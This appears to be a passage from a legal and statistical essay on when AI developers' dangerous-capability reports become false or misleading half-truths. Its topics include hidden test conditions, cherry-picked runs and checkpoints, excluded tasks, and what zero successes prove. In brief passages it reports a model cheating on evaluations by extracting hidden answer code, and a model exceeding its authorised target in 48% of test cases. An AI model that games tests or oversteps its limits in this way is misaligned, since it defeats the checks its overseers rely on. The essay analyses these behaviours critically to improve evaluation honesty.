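Cases about the side effects of medicines show how materiality depends on the reader. The reports about Zicam could be material to Matrixx's investors. But Crowell & Moring's *Materiality Rules* (2017) reports that another appeal court dismissed a claim that the drug company Genentech had suppressed data about a cancer drug's side effects. The person suing had not shown that the data was material to the government's decision to pay for the drug. Patients might well have cared about the data, but the claim concerned the government's decision, not theirs.

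A public system card has no single intended reader. An investor may not care about an omitted score of 2 out of 20 if it brings no new costs, but a hospital worried about attacks on its network might. A member of the public may not know whether 2 out of 20 is a high score and will probably rely on the plain statement that the model lacks the capability. A specialist might doubt a score of zero and look for a description of the tools, but even a specialist cannot correct for an unpublished result.

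The state bans do not specify which readers an error must matter to. Since the bans concern catastrophic risk, it would make little sense to consider only investors, whose losses do not count as property damage under those laws. A court could instead consider the people who use system cards to make decisions about safety, such as customers' security teams, independent researchers and officials. Journalists and the public often learn about a card through these readers. This approach would give technical details their proper weight without assuming that every citizen reads confidence intervals. But it should not excuse a plainly false summary because experts would have seen through it, since many readers see only the summary. Consumer protection law has its own test, based on consumers' choices.

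The materiality of an error is easier to assess in a confidential filing because the recipient and the decision are usually known. In Gaudin's case, officials who ran the mortgage programmes testified about why they needed the information, and an AI regulator could do the same. Small technical details may matter more in a filing than in a system card. If a developer misidentified the version of the model it had tested, most of the public would not notice, but a regulator deciding whether to order a new test might rely on the version stated.

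A regulator may also know facts that the public does not. Suppose an employee told the regulator about the 5 out of 20 before the developer filed its false sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance *Elements Of Perjury* says that false testimony can be material even if it did not influence or mislead anyone. On that approach, the sentence would still be material. Under *Escobar*, the developer could argue that the sentence was immaterial because the regulator knew the truth and did nothing, but the regulator's inaction would be weaker evidence if it was still investigating.

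### Whether catastrophe makes every error material

Weighing probability against magnitude might seem to put no limit on materiality when the potential harm is catastrophic. If an attack could kill a million people, an error that hides a one-in-a-million increase in its probability hides one expected death. A court that applied this arithmetic literally could find almost any mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation material. Developers would then have good reason to publish the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court warned about.

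The main reply is that a court should consider how much the error changes the estimated probability of the catastrophe. A misspelled task name does not change that probability, however many lives are at stake. The evidence must also be able to support the supposed change. Nobody can detect a one-in-a-million difference in risk from 20 tasks, so a claim that an error had concealed one would be speculation. In *TSC*, the Court rejected the word "might" because it suggested "mere possibility, however unlikely".

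This reply does not fully answer the objection. When an error bears on whether a model can help cause mass deaths, a fairly modest change in probability will often be material, and developers will face more liability for these errors than for similar ones about a model's writing ability. That seems reasonable, since the state laws apply only to catastrophic risk. Some errors about dangerous capabilities will still be trivial.

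Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a particular attack on each attempt. It would succeed at least once in about 87% of tests that allow 200 attempts, 84% of tests that allow 180, and 2% of tests that allow only 2. If a developer reports 200 failed attempts but ran only 180, the error barely changes the evidence. If it ran only 2, the failures are almost no evidence about whether the model can carry out the attack, so the error is material, even though the potential catastrophe is the same in both cases.

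## Unstated elicitation effort and test conditions

A developer that reports a model's failures without the number of attempts may have written nothing false, but readers cannot tell how much the failures prove. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is "just a claim about a testing configuration". The most important conditions are the model version, whether its safeguards were on, the tools, time and computing power it had, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

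The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that testers obtained and the score that the same model could reach with more effort. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant effort is that of someone who wants to misuse the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines the aim of elicitation as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach through fine-tuning, prompting or extra computing power. The paper states that there will always be some way to raise a score, and that nobody has settled how much effort is enough. A developer can still report what its testers did, even though it cannot report the exact size of the gap.

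### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one success is about 40%.

The number of attempts per task would make a large difference to the example report. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each of the 20 tasks on any one attempt, then with one attempt per task it would score 0 about 36% of the time and reach the developer's threshold of 4 only about 2% of the time. With ten attempts per task, it would score 8 on average and reach the threshold about 98% of the time.

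Published tests have allowed models different numbers of attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 10 attempts for a joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's own tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have about a 40%, 46% and 79% chance, respectively, of solving it at least once.

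Testers can estimate such scores from a fixed pool of runs. If they run a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of k runs contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. OpenAI computed its 12-attempt scores for o3 and o4-mini from 16 runs. By this formula, a task that a model completed in only one of the 16 runs would add about 6% to a single-attempt average and 75% to a 12-attempt average.

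Extra attempts help much less when all of a model's successes come from a few easy tasks. A model that always completes 1 of the 20 tasks and never completes the other 19 also has an average success rate of 5%, but ten attempts would leave its score at 1. To interpret a score, a reader should ideally have the results for each task as well as the number of attempts.

Allowing more attempts can also mislead. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that someone can restart from attacks that leave a trace. An attacker with a copy of a program can search it for weaknesses as often as they like, so a score over many attempts fairly measures the danger. But if a login page locks accounts after several failures, an attacker may have only one real chance, and a score over 200 attempts would exaggerate the risk.

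Briefly stating the test conditions is often enough to prevent a misunderstanding. Simon Willison, a software developer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled software. Without those three words, readers would probably take 99.2% for the first-attempt success rate, which could have been as low as 70% if the attempts were independent.

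### Measured effects of other conditions

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve, show how much a result can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Its best score was 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

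ARC Prize labelled both figures, but many readers saw only the higher one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With the same harness, the score still rose substantially, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

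The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement also gives the 99.9% without naming a harness. OpenAI knew that such settings could matter a great deal, since in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Puzzle games don't test catastrophic risk, so the state bans would probably not cover this omission. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer would instead be tempted to use a weaker harness, which makes the model look safer.

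Researchers have also found large effects on hacking tests. Wei and colleagues studied how much an attacker could improve an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, with eight hours of computing on one advanced AI chip. The attacker could allow more attempts or longer interactions, let the model refine its own prompts and workflow, or train it on its own successes, but could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge. On 36 test challenges, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. This shows that a fairly small amount of computing can matter, but a developer could not use the figure to correct its own scores, because the challenges came from a competition for high school students and the model was much smaller than a frontier model.

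The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) improved frontier models' performance just by letting them work longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. These gains required no particular technical skill from the person running the attack.

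In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluations typically allow, and that they solved some previously unsolved tasks. The Decoder reports gains of up to 25% from an AISI study of seven benchmarks, though the typical gain may be a good deal lower. But if a test stops while the score is still rising, the result depends on the token budget as well as the model's ability.

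The largest effect came from a scoring rule. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

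| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A developer that quoted only the 11.3 hours would correctly report the result of METR's standard method, but its readers would not know that treating the same runs differently gives a figure more than 20 times higher. The standard method makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest software work, but it is less obviously right for judging danger, since an attacker may value a model that finds ways around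 the rules.

A comparison between models is hard to interpret when it is unclear whether both had safeguards. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0% of cases. OpenAI stated this condition only for Sol. If Astra had safeguards, they might explain some or all of the difference; otherwise, the fall from 48% to 0% reflects a change in the model.

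### Silence, half-truths and literal truth

Whether an omission is unlawful often depends on what else the speaker said about the same subject. The leading authority in securities law is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell about 41%.

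Moab Partners, an investor, sued under a rule against omitting material facts when the omission makes "statements made" misleading. The Court unanimously held that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. The Court also gave the example of a seller who tells a half-truth by mentioning two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might cut through it.

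The Court left open exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth. On remand, the Second Circuit dismissed the pure-omission claims under this rule but revived the half-truth claims in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* (2024). An investor could therefore still sue over Macquarie's silence about the sulphur limit if that silence made another of the company's statements misleading.

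The California, New York and Illinois bans also apply to statements, so state courts may well adopt the same distinction, although a ruling on a federal securities rule does not bind them. Reporting a score of 0 out of 20 could then be a half-truth if the developer did not disclose that its testers used weak tools.

*Macquarie* also undermines a possible argument against a silent developer. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so readers might reasonably take silence to mean there was nothing to report. Moab similarly argued that investors know companies must disclose important trends. The Court replied that this would turn every breach of a disclosure duty into a misleading statement. On that reasoning, an authority would have to punish a missing assessment under the reporting duty rather than the false-statement ban.

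Laws that forbid only "false" statements cover even fewer omissions. Patrick Thompson, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Thompson v. United States* (2025), borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $109,000. After the bank failed, he received a bill for about $269,000, including interest, and disputed it by saying he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him of knowingly making a false statement to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over collection of the loans. The lower courts upheld the conviction, reasoning that his statements were at least misleading.

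The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because a misleading statement can be true. For example, a surgeon might truthfully tell a patient that he has done an operation a hundred times without mentioning that 99 of the patients died. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether a jury could find Thompson's words false in context. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the jury had already answered that question against him.

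Justice Samuel Alito illustrated the role of context with a child who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate. When her mother asks whether she ate them all, she says she ate three. The words are literally true, but as an answer they mean that she ate *only* three, which is false. Similarly, if a regulator asked for a model's highest score on 20 tasks and the developer gave the zero despite having a result of 5, its answer would be false. In a system card, where nobody has asked a question, the zero might be misleading but not false.

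The *Thompson* decision interprets one criminal statute, but its reasoning helps explain the state bans. The Court pointed out that many other laws forbid both "false" and "misleading" statements, and that "misleading" would be superfluous if "false" already covered misleading statements. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it use both words, which supports reading them to cover half-truths.

### When a missing condition is a half-truth

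These cases and the materiality requirement suggest that omitting a condition turns a correct score into a half-truth if the report leads readers to assume something false about that condition and the error matters to them. Otherwise, the omission is ordinary brevity. Whether the developer knew about the problem is a separate question about state of mind.

Readers' assumptions depend partly on the wording. An unqualified statement that a model cannot do something implies that testers tried seriously to get it to do so. Two scores placed side by side imply that testers evaluated both models under similar conditions.

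Readers who know what a developer has promised about elicitation will also naturally assume that its tests kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer promises to scale elicitation to the resources available to relevant attackers. The framework mentions fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, and whichever tools will maximise the model's performance. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75% and wanted more detail about the attacker resources it assumed. If the testers gave the model only basic tools and one attempt, publishing the model's score without saying so would be a half-truth, and possibly also a misleading statement about compliance with the framework.

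The same condition can be essential in one report and trivial in another:

| Missing condition | Probably a half-truth | Probably ordinary brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testers used a weaker early version, and the report describes the released model | The versions differ only in ways that do not affect the tested skill |
| Safeguards | The model refused the tasks, and the report presents this as inability | The report claims only that the product as sold blocks the tasks |
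| Tools | Widely available tools would have raised the score substantially | The report omits the version number of a standard tool |
| Time and tokens | The score was still rising when the budget ran out | The score had levelled off well before the limit |
| Attempts | The model had one attempt at tasks that an attacker could repeat | The report rounds 198 attempts to 200 |
| Scoring rule | Another reasonable rule would put the score above a threshold | Reasonable rules give nearly the same score |

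A bare score with no claim or promise attached is harder to judge. A specialist who reads "0 of 20" will notice that the number of attempts is missing and treat the result with caution. For that reader, the gap is close to a pure omission. A manager deciding whether to buy the model may not know that the number of attempts matters and will probably read the zero as a fact about the model. The developer therefore has a better defence if the bare score appears in a technical appendix than in a summary for customers.

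A developer does not have to repeat every condition each time it mentions a score. If a system card states the conditions clearly beside the main table, a short reference to the result a few pages later is unlikely to mislead anyone. A short reference in a press release is more likely to mislead, because many people will read the release without opening the card. If a journalist drops a condition that the developer stated prominently, the journalist is responsible for the omission, not the developer.

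A developer also does not have to warn readers that someone may eventually find a better method, because counting every untried method as a missing condition would make every score a half-truth. As the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge, a score can always be improved, so an informed reader will not take any score as the maximum.

The example report does not state the quality of the tools. Its claim that the model "does not have this capability" implies that better tools would not have taken the model past the threshold. They did, so the omission is a fairly clear half-truth. The developer could have described the test fairly by writing that the model completed none of the 20 tasks "with basic tools and one attempt per task", although leaving out the known result of 5 would still raise the separate issue of selective reporting.

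### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Developers have good reasons not to publish every detail of a test. A harness that gets unusually good results from a model can be commercially valuable, and prompts that make a model better at hacking would also help criminals. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside evaluators' reports for sensitive intellectual property.

However, the objection hardly applies to some of the most important conditions. Stating the number of attempts, the token budget or whether the safeguards were on gives an attacker very little to use. For its 32-step hacking test, AISI published the token budgets and number of runs for each model. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across 10 runs, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

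The objection is stronger for tools and training methods, but a developer can often describe the level of effort without giving instructions. It could state that its testers fine-tuned the model on hacking tasks and that it is withholding the method for security reasons. State law generally requires a note of that kind when a large developer redacts a report.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of an evaluator disclosing such limits. METR states at the start that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after the review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

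Labelling a redaction does not always remove the false impression. If a report puts "tools redacted" next to a score of zero, readers cannot tell whether the tools were weak, and a confident claim that the model lacks the capability will encourage them to think the tools were strong. A developer that cannot reveal the fact needed to correct this impression could still report that the model completed none of the tasks under conditions the developer cannot fully describe, without claiming that the model lacks the capability. This would protect the secret, but the result would reassure customers and regulators less.

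## Selective reporting of runs, tasks and model versions

A developer can run a test many times, or in several ways, and publish only the most reassuring result. Even if the number is accurate and the report includes every condition behind it, readers will assume the result is typical, when the developer chose it because it was unusually low.

A developer can report selectively by testing several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and publishing only the score of the one that looks safest. It can also drop tasks after seeing the scores. Suppose the developer in the example report decided that two of the five tasks its model had completed with better tools were flawed. Removing them would lower the score from 5 out of 20 to 3 out of 18, or about 17%, which is below the threshold for extra safeguards.

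A developer can also stop testing as soon as it gets a low score, or analyse the same runs in several ways and publish only one analysis. METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer with the same three results could have published only one.

### How far selection can move a score

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each of 50 tasks that test a dangerous capability, and the developer runs the test ten times. The model will complete 15 tasks per run on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 3.2. The lowest of ten independent runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below that, at about 10 tasks, or 20%. A developer that reports only the lowest run therefore understates the model's success rate by about a third.

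Choosing which run to report also makes it easier to get under a threshold. If the framework requires extra safeguards at 20%, a developer has to score below that to avoid them. A single run of this test has about a 4% chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one of ten runs does is about 34%. A developer that stops at the first score below 20%, with a limit of ten runs, has the same 34% chance and leaves fewer high scores for an investigator to find than one that always completes all ten.

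These figures assume that the model is equally likely to complete every task. If it always completed the same 15 tasks and never completed the others, every run would score 30% and the developer could not pick a higher-scoring one. Real tests probably fall between these two cases, so the bias will often be smaller than a third.

Running a test ten times is good practice if the developer reports all ten runs. The average of the ten would be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with about 13 points for a single run.

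### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A well-documented dispute about selective reporting in AI comes from marketing, where developers want high scores. It concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

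"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. These counts come from a sample of comparisons collected between January and March 2025, which the researchers used to work out which companies had supplied the anonymous models. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

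Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less reliable, because its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

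LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the real leaderboard. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that any provider could test variants if there was capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

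Chance can easily explain the 17-point gap between the two identical copies because, as LMArena points out, their margins of error overlapped. But a developer that can choose between scores benefits from chance. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points, as those two did, the best of them would score roughly 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove that advantage.

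Developers have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous capabilities, because a low score makes the model look safer. The highest of the ten runs in the earlier calculation averages about 40%, so a developer could use the same ten runs to report 40% in an advertisement and 20% in a risk assessment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with positive results. If the trials measured whether a model helps novices make a weapon, a developer would be tempted to publish only the ones where it did not help.

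Selective reporting is also harder to detect in tests for dangerous capabilities than in public voting. The public keeps voting on a model after its release, and competitors have a strong incentive to complain about an inflated score. But nobody outside the company continues a private hacking test after the company publishes the system card.

LMArena also argued that testing many variants helps companies find their best models. Similarly, a developer that tests ten checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest hacking score may really have chosen a safer model, but part of the low score will be luck. The developer can correct for this by retesting the chosen checkpoint and publishing the new score.

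### *United States v. Harkonen*

The most relevant American prosecution was of W. Scott Harkonen, and it concerned a drug trial. Harkonen was the chief executive of InterMune, whose main source of revenue was the drug Actimmune. The company tested it on patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and Rao, 2013) sets out the prosecution's account.

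Before seeing any results, the researchers chose the outcomes, or endpoints, they would measure. The primary endpoint was how long patients lived without their lungs getting worse. They also set ten secondary endpoints, with survival ranked seventh, and eight exploratory ones. InterMune would treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value was 0.05 or less, meaning a difference at least that large would occur no more than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing.

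The trial failed. The p-value for the primary endpoint was 0.52, and none of the ten secondary endpoints met the 0.05 level. The data suggested 40% fewer deaths among patients who took the drug, but with a p-value of 0.084. The company's chief biostatistician then looked at survival among patients with better lung function, and Harkonen ordered two more analyses. One divided patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using definitions that InterMune chose. The other combined the mild and moderate cases. In the combined group, 6 of the 126 patients on the drug died, compared with 21 of the 128 on a placebo, giving a p-value of 0.004. Among the severe cases, patients on the drug died at a higher rate than those on the placebo.

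In August 2002 InterMune issued a press release with a headline announcing data "Demonstrating Survival Benefit" and a subheading claiming a 70% reduction in deaths among patients with mild to moderate disease. The company admitted in the release that the primary endpoint had not reached statistical significance, but did not mention that the secondary endpoints had also failed or that it had found the 70% figure by re-analysing the data after the trial. It also predicted peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year.

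The prosecution had unusually strong evidence of what Harkonen knew. Thomas Fleming, who chaired the trial's outside monitoring committee, had told him the trial had not shown that the drug worked. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned him that the survival data could not yield a meaningful p-value. Harkonen had said that his staff would "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they wanted. He withheld some of the analyses from the FDA to avoid appearing to have searched the data repeatedly, and he stopped the company's clinical staff from reviewing the press release.

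Fleming explained the statistical problem to the jury with the example of a marksman who hits a target. Anyone judging the marksman's skill would want to know how many shots he had taken.

The jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013). It held that a statement can be fraudulent without being literally false, and that his "scientific methods were not on trial", only the way he had presented the results. It also upheld the sentence, noting that the government had failed to identify an actual victim.

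The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2013 (Walsh, 2013, *Harkonen's Supreme Court Petition Denied*). Harkonen then asked the lower courts to vacate the conviction, relying partly on the *Matrixx* ruling that evidence can matter without being statistically significant. The Ninth Circuit called his new evidence "compelling" but found that the trial had not caused a manifest injustice (*United States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D*, 2017). President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The White House (2021) attributed the conviction to "a misleading caption in a press release".

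### Whether the court punished a statistical opinion

Many scientists objected to the verdict because researchers often look for patterns in subgroups and disagree about what those patterns mean. Grens reports in *Criminal Hype* that Steven Goodman, a biostatistician at Stanford, said that if courts applied the same rule to scientists, "a sizable proportion of them might be in jail today". Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who co-wrote a brief supporting Harkonen, argues on his website, Schachtman Law, that the claimed benefit was an inference and therefore an opinion. He also thinks the conviction would put many expert witnesses at risk of prosecution.

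The statistical part of this objection has some merit. The trial had 19 planned endpoints, and InterMune ran three further analyses. If the drug did nothing and all 22 analyses were independent, at least one would produce a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 8% of the time. The real figure is uncertain, because the analyses overlapped and InterMune could have divided the patients in many other ways. But this suggests the result was weak evidence rather than none, and a reasonable scientist could have thought it worth pursuing. A later trial designed for patients with mild to moderate disease found no benefit, according to Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013).

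The jury also heard only one side of the scientific argument, because Harkonen's lawyers decided not to call their own experts. The declarations that helped him most first appeared at sentencing. Verrilli and colleagues replied that those declarations showed at most that a survival benefit was a defensible inference from inconclusive data, whereas the press release presented the benefit as proven.

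That reply is persuasive, because Harkonen could have expressed his opinion without hiding how he reached it. InterMune's former senior director of biostatistics testified that this type of analysis is "good science" when it suggests ideas for future studies, but that the press release overstated how conclusive the results were. Harkonen could probably have lawfully announced that the trial had missed its goals, but that a later look at milder cases suggested a survival benefit worth testing. The brief also discusses *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, in which the Second Circuit rejected a false-advertising claim over a disputed scientific article whose authors had accurately described their data and methods.

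Pink Sheet's *PhRMA Offers “No Reasonable Expert” Standard For Addressing Fraud Charges* reports that the drug industry's trade association proposed a more protective standard, which would presumably allow a fraud charge only if no reasonable expert could agree with the claim. For AI evaluations, this standard would protect almost any conclusion about danger, since experts disagree about most such conclusions. It would also fail to address the problem in Harkonen's case, because even experts who would have accepted his conclusion needed to know how many analyses he had run.

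A developer tells a half-truth if it runs a test ten times, averages 30%, and publishes only the lowest score as "20% on 50 tasks". Readers will assume that 20% is a fair estimate of the model's success rate. The developer could avoid misleading them by publishing all ten scores, even if it then argued that the lowest was the most realistic.

The Harkonen case is a limited guide to how courts would treat a system card. The 2013 decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, and wire fraud requires a specific intent to deceive. According to Stanford Law School, prosecutors would rarely have such strong evidence of that intent. The state bans on false statements about catastrophic risk do not require intent to deceive, so a developer could breach them without making a remark like Harkonen's about slicing the data.

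### Excluding broken tasks

Developers sometimes have good reasons to exclude a result. A server may crash during a run, or an answer key may mark a correct solution as wrong. Keeping such results would make the score less accurate. The exclusion is legitimate if the developer would have made it regardless of the model's score.

A developer can bias a score even when it has a good reason for excluding each task. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an impossible task counts as a failure and makes the model look safer, while a task with an accidental shortcut counts as a success and makes it look more dangerous. If the developer checks only successes for defects, it will remove the tasks with shortcuts but keep the impossible ones, and the final score will be too low. It should therefore check failures just as carefully.

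If the developer excluded tasks before seeing any scores, or under a written rule applied to every task, it can usually state only how many tasks remained. Otherwise, it should also state how many it removed and why, and give the score with those tasks included. In the earlier example, it could report 3 out of 18 and explain that the score was 5 out of 20 before it removed two solved tasks as flawed. Readers who disagreed could then recalculate the score, as they could with the two shortcut solutions Google counted for Gemini 3 Pro.

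Developers also do trial runs to find bugs in their tools, and readers do not need the results of every one. However, a developer should decide whether a run is a trial before seeing the score.

In the example report, the scores of 0 and 5 came from different tools, so averaging them would make little sense. The 5 is better evidence of what a capable attacker could achieve, so a developer that publishes the 0 should publish the 5 beside it.

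### Pre-registration and a count of all runs

Pre-registration means recording a plan, with a verifiable date, before seeing the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks whether the people who built an evaluation registered its design in advance, including their criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. McCaslin and colleagues would also accept a plan that the developer shared only with a credible third party, which would suit weapons-related tests.

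A plan can also prevent researchers from choosing a convenient model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their methods and the rules for deciding which future models would count. They then tested six models released after that date, using the first as the main test and the others as follow-ups. An AI developer could similarly commit to publishing results for the checkpoint it releases, even if another checkpoint looks safer in testing.

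*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers generally recommend pre-registration but find that it can cause more stress and longer projects. In danger testing, a greater concern is that a rigid plan would keep testers from changing their methods as they learn. If a team finds halfway through that a better prompt doubles the model's score, it should use that prompt, because the test would otherwise be less realistic. The plan could instead let testers improve their methods freely, as long as the developer reports each major change and the scores before and after it.

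A dishonest developer could also run the test privately, find a version that gives a low score, and then register that version as the plan. Publishing a count of all runs would make this harder. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. A reader who knows that a score of 20% was the lowest of ten runs can infer that the model's true success rate is probably nearer 30%. The developer would have to define a run in advance, perhaps as any attempt at the full set of tasks that produces a score.

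Reporting the number of runs would also simplify enforcement. Without that number, a court has to decide whether a score reported alone implied that no other runs existed. If a developer claims to have run a test once and its computing logs show ten runs, the claim is false. Illinois's independent auditors could check such a claim against the logs without settling any dispute about statistics.

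## Claims that a model cannot or will not do something

A developer can report every run and every test condition and still mislead readers with the conclusion it draws. When a model has failed all its attempts at a dangerous task, the developer might write any of four sentences:

- "We observed no success."
- "The model's success rate is below x%."
- "The model lacks the capability."
- "The model is safe to deploy."

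The first claim is true if the log is accurate. The second is an inference about attempts that nobody made, and the third extends to tools and methods that the testers never tried. The fourth is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. It does not depend on the third, because a developer may decide that a dangerous model is safe enough behind strong safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on that basis in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both models reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI tightened its restrictions on riskier requests.

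### What zero successes prove

Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes, so a tester can work out how high p would have to be for that run to happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

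p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate after zero successes in n trials.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no successes in the test would be less than 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the testers already knew about the model, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

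In the example report, the model completed none of 20 tasks, so the bound is 14%. That is below the developer's 20% threshold, so the developer could fairly have written that the model was probably under the threshold in the conditions it tested. With only ten tasks, the bound would have been 26%, so a score of zero would not have supported even that claim.

A serious risk can remain even when the bound is low. If a model's true rate is exactly at the bound, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another n attempts. A developer that sees 100 straight failures therefore cannot rule out that an attacker with 100 attempts would very probably succeed.

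The bound also covers only the tasks and the elicitation that produced the failures. The formula uses the number of attempts and does not account for better tools, so the other team's 25% does not contradict the bound of 14%. The trials must also be independent. If all 20 tasks begin with the same step and the model cannot complete it, the 20 failures are closer to one repeated failure, and the bound for a single trial is 95%.

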